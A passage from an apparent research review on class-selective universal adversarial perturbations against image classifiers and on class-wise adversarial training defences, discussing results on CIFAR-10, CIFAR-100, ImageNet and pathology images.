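The attack becomes less selective as the attacker targets more classes. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-19, five target classes lost 54.5 points, ten lost 42.7 and twenty lost 36.7, while the loss in the spared classes rose from 17.0 to 23.3 points. Selectivity recovered when more than 90 of the 100 classes were targets. A class's loss also depends on which other classes the attacker targets. Food containers lost 52.4 points when targeted alone and flowers lost 33.8, but together they averaged 29.7. If flowers lost as much as before, food containers lost only about half as much.

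### Groups that resist even when chosen

Attackers can only partly control which classes survive. Zhang and colleagues attacked each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes and found some much harder to fool than others. VGG-19 and ResNet-56 both kept more than half of their accuracy on flowers but lost 86–90% of their accuracy on outdoor scenes.

Accuracy on images of people also fell relatively little, by 32 percentage points on VGG-19 and 33 on ResNet-56, but mainly because the networks recognised only about half of these images before the attack. As a share of the original accuracy, the drops were 61% and 67%, not far below the average for all groups.

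Measured this way, the 20 groups' losses on the two networks have a correlation of 0.89, or 0.87 without flowers. Each group has 500 test images, so sampling noise has little effect on this figure. How easily a selective attack fools a network on a group therefore depends partly on the group itself or on how image classifiers represent it. Gupta and colleagues likewise found similar class rates on two ImageNet networks.

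A selective attack may have a low rate because the chosen classes are far from their boundaries in every shared direction, or because the directions that move them also move the classes that the attacker wants to spare. The second cause is plausible for flowers, because on ResNet-56 the attack on them damaged the other 95 classes more than the attack on any other group did. Attacking flowers without the penalty for disturbing other classes would distinguish the two causes, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

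On ImageNet, the resistant group varied by network. Space objects lost 35% of their accuracy on VGG-16 but 73% on ResNet-50, where frogs lost 69%. Each group had three classes and 150 test images, so these percentages are less certain than those for CIFAR-100.

In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the task harder by also choosing the label that the attacked class should receive. Their perturbation is designed to move images from one source class to that label while keeping other images from receiving it. It moved about 80% of the source images to the chosen label on CIFAR-10 and about 75% on ImageNet.

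Much of the result depended on how heavily the objective weighted the spared classes. On ImageNet, increasing this weight a hundredfold reduced the share of source images that reached the chosen label from 98% to 0%, and the share for the other classes from 60.6% to 0.1%. At the highest weight the perturbation had almost no effect, so a class can appear resistant because the attack has become ineffective.

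The attack was most selective on German road signs. In one case it gave the chosen label to every sign of the source class but to fewer than 2% of other signs. Benz and colleagues speculate that this was easy because images of the same sign vary so little. If so, classes with little variation are good targets for a selective attack, which would count against the spread claim. However, they did not measure the variation, and road signs differ from photographs of animals in many other ways.

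### A pattern for one tissue and images from new patients

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper on microscope images, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made one pattern for each of nine tissue classes. These patterns cut accuracy from 97.37% to 1.42% on the images used to make them, but only to 29.80% on new images from 50 other patients.

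The class-specific patterns caused a loss of 96 points on the images used to make them and 68 points on images from new patients. About 70% of the effect therefore carried over, which suggests that many images of the same tissue share a direction across the decision boundary. The rest of the effect depended on details of the images used to make the patterns. The loss would have been equal on both sets if all images of a tissue shared one direction, and close to zero on the new images if each had its own. Patterns made for single images did almost nothing to new images.

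Those details may not be permanent features of the class. When Benz and colleagues increased the number of training images per class from 50 to 1,000, the share of unseen source images sent to the chosen label rose from 50% to 96% on ImageNet and from 46.7% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10. More training images might also narrow the gap for tissue. Differences between patients, such as how strongly the slides were stained, could also explain part of that gap.

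The 29.80% is an average over the nine tissues, so the direction could be weakly shared in every tissue, or strongly shared in most and absent in a few.

Wang and colleagues also report that the patterns had little effect on other tissues, although the patterns were not optimised to spare any. This conflicts with the CIFAR-100 result of Zhang and colleagues, where a pattern made from five classes did nearly as much damage to the other 95. How much a class shares its vulnerable directions with other classes evidently varies with the data, the network or the attack.

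### Training against one perturbation per class

Adversarial training can use universal perturbations instead of image-specific ones. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, treated this as a game in which the network is trained to classify perturbed images correctly while a single shared perturbation is adjusted throughout training to cause errors. Updating both at the same time adds almost no computation.

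Benz, Zhang and two colleagues (2021) argued in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that a single perturbation is poorly suited to adversarial training because it does not affect all classes equally. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a shared perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird". Average accuracy across all ten classes was 20.9%, so if birds stayed above 90%, the other nine averaged about 13%.

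They expected some imbalance because universal perturbations contain features of a particular class. If this one contained bird features, it probably pushed images toward the bird class and so left birds protected, like the dominant classes in the speech experiments. A separate perturbation for each class brought all ten classes, including birds, to around 10% or below, so birds were not resistant to every shared perturbation.

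The new training method keeps one perturbation νc for each class c and solves

min over θ of Σc max over νc of the average loss on x + νc,

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is an image of class c, and every νc stays within the size limit. All perturbations start at zero. For each batch of training images, the algorithm

1. adds νc to the images of class c, for every class in the batch
2. calculates how the loss would change with the weights and with the perturbations
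3. adjusts the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it
4. cuts any pixel change that exceeds the limit back to it.

The perturbations carry over to the next batch, so they keep adapting to the network. Only frog images carry the frog perturbation, so the network could learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the frog. Step 3 works against this by changing any perturbation that helps the network. The test images are either clean or share one perturbation across all classes, so the network can't use the perturbation to identify the class.

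| Data and network | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| | image-specific perturbations | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| | one shared perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| | one perturbation per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| | image-specific perturbations | 56.2% | 54.7% |
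| | one shared perturbation | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| | one perturbation per class | 70.3% | 68.2% |

The class-wise method was the most robust on both datasets, and the universal attack barely reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its advantage over training with a single shared perturbation may be 3 points rather than 5. On a wider network, the class-wise method reached 94.8% under attack and the group's own version of the older method reached 89.8%, but Shafahi and colleagues had reported up to 91.8% for the older method.

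### Did the weak classes gain at the expense of the strong?

Such a trade is a real possibility, because researchers sometimes seek it when they try to even out robustness against image-specific attacks. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several methods that adjust loss weights or margins for each class, including DAFA, which encourages trade-offs between similar classes. Uneven robustness between classes persists despite the many attempts to solve it that *GF-Score* (2026) lists.

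After training with one shared perturbation, the weakest CIFAR-10 classes under attack were "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog". The class-wise method made all four much more robust. Benz and his colleagues plotted the class accuracies without tabulating them, but average accuracy under attack rose by 4.5 points, or 45 points summed over the ten classes. If the other six classes stayed the same, the four weakest gained about 11 points on average. The stronger classes could have lost a little if the weaker ones gained more than that, but there is no sign that they lost much. Average accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1 points.

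Compared with ordinary training, the class-wise method lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.2 on CIFAR-100. The group did not report which classes lost accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 loss is large enough that it could include severe drops in a few classes.

"Bird" was the only class that the shared perturbation did not harm in the ordinary network, but it was among the four weakest classes after training with one shared perturbation. A class's resistance in one network may therefore not survive retraining on the same images. Both the network and the perturbation had changed, so this result doesn't show which of them made birds vulnerable.

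Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balanced Universal Perturbations for Adversarial Training*, tried to correct the imbalance while keeping the perturbation universal. They optimized it to spread fooled images over many wrong labels. Their attack outperformed the usual one, and training with it improved both clean accuracy and robustness. In the speech experiments, by contrast, barring the dominant classes weakened the attack. Optimizing for a variety of wrong labels may work better than excluding one or two and letting another dominate.

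### Is boundary geometry what changed?

As in the speech experiments, different classes survived different attacks on the same network, so a fixed ranking of classes by geometry can't explain the results. The position of the boundary in each direction could still explain them, because a perturbation that fools aircraft and spares most other classes must move aircraft across a boundary without moving most other classes across one.

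Training also changes the network, which could make a class more resistant in several ways. Its images may end up further from every boundary, the boundary may bend towards them less, or the shortest perturbations that carry them across it may stop pointing in common directions, as Gupta and colleagues found on MNIST after adversarial training. Attacking the class-wise trained networks one image at a time would help to separate these possibilities. If image-specific attacks still succeeded with small perturbations, the margins would still be small, and the training would mainly have removed the shared directions. Benz and colleagues reported only universal attacks on these networks.

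Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) came closest to intervening on geometry in *Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training*. They analysed adversarial images from existing training methods on CIFAR-10 and argued that training with a shared perturbation leads to more errors with larger positive curvature. They attributed this to the parts of the perturbation that relate to other classes, and trained with a separate perturbation for each class instead. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the method defended networks better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Curvature motivated the design, but better accuracy doesn't show that reduced curvature caused the improvement. Showing that would require measuring each class's boundary before and after training.

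The estimator in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* could provide part of this measurement. It moves along the boundary towards an image, treats the stretch between two successive boundary points as part of a circle, and calculates the curvature from the circle's size. It needs only the network's predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the curvature was between −0.63 and 1.58 in an ordinary network, depending on the distance from the image, and between −3.41 and −0.74 in seven robust ones. Sorting the images by class would be easy, but the estimate has no sign, so it can't show whether the boundary bends towards an image or away from it.

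Another defence uses neither class labels to make its perturbations nor any measure of the boundary. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, noticed that under a universal perturbation a few features dominate the activations in a network's deeper layers. They trained networks to classify images correctly even when this happens. Across seven networks, the success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. The training must also have moved the boundaries, since the same perturbed images now receive different labels. A change in boundary geometry after training could therefore result from the network relying on different features, and measuring the geometry before and after would not by itself show which change came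 first.
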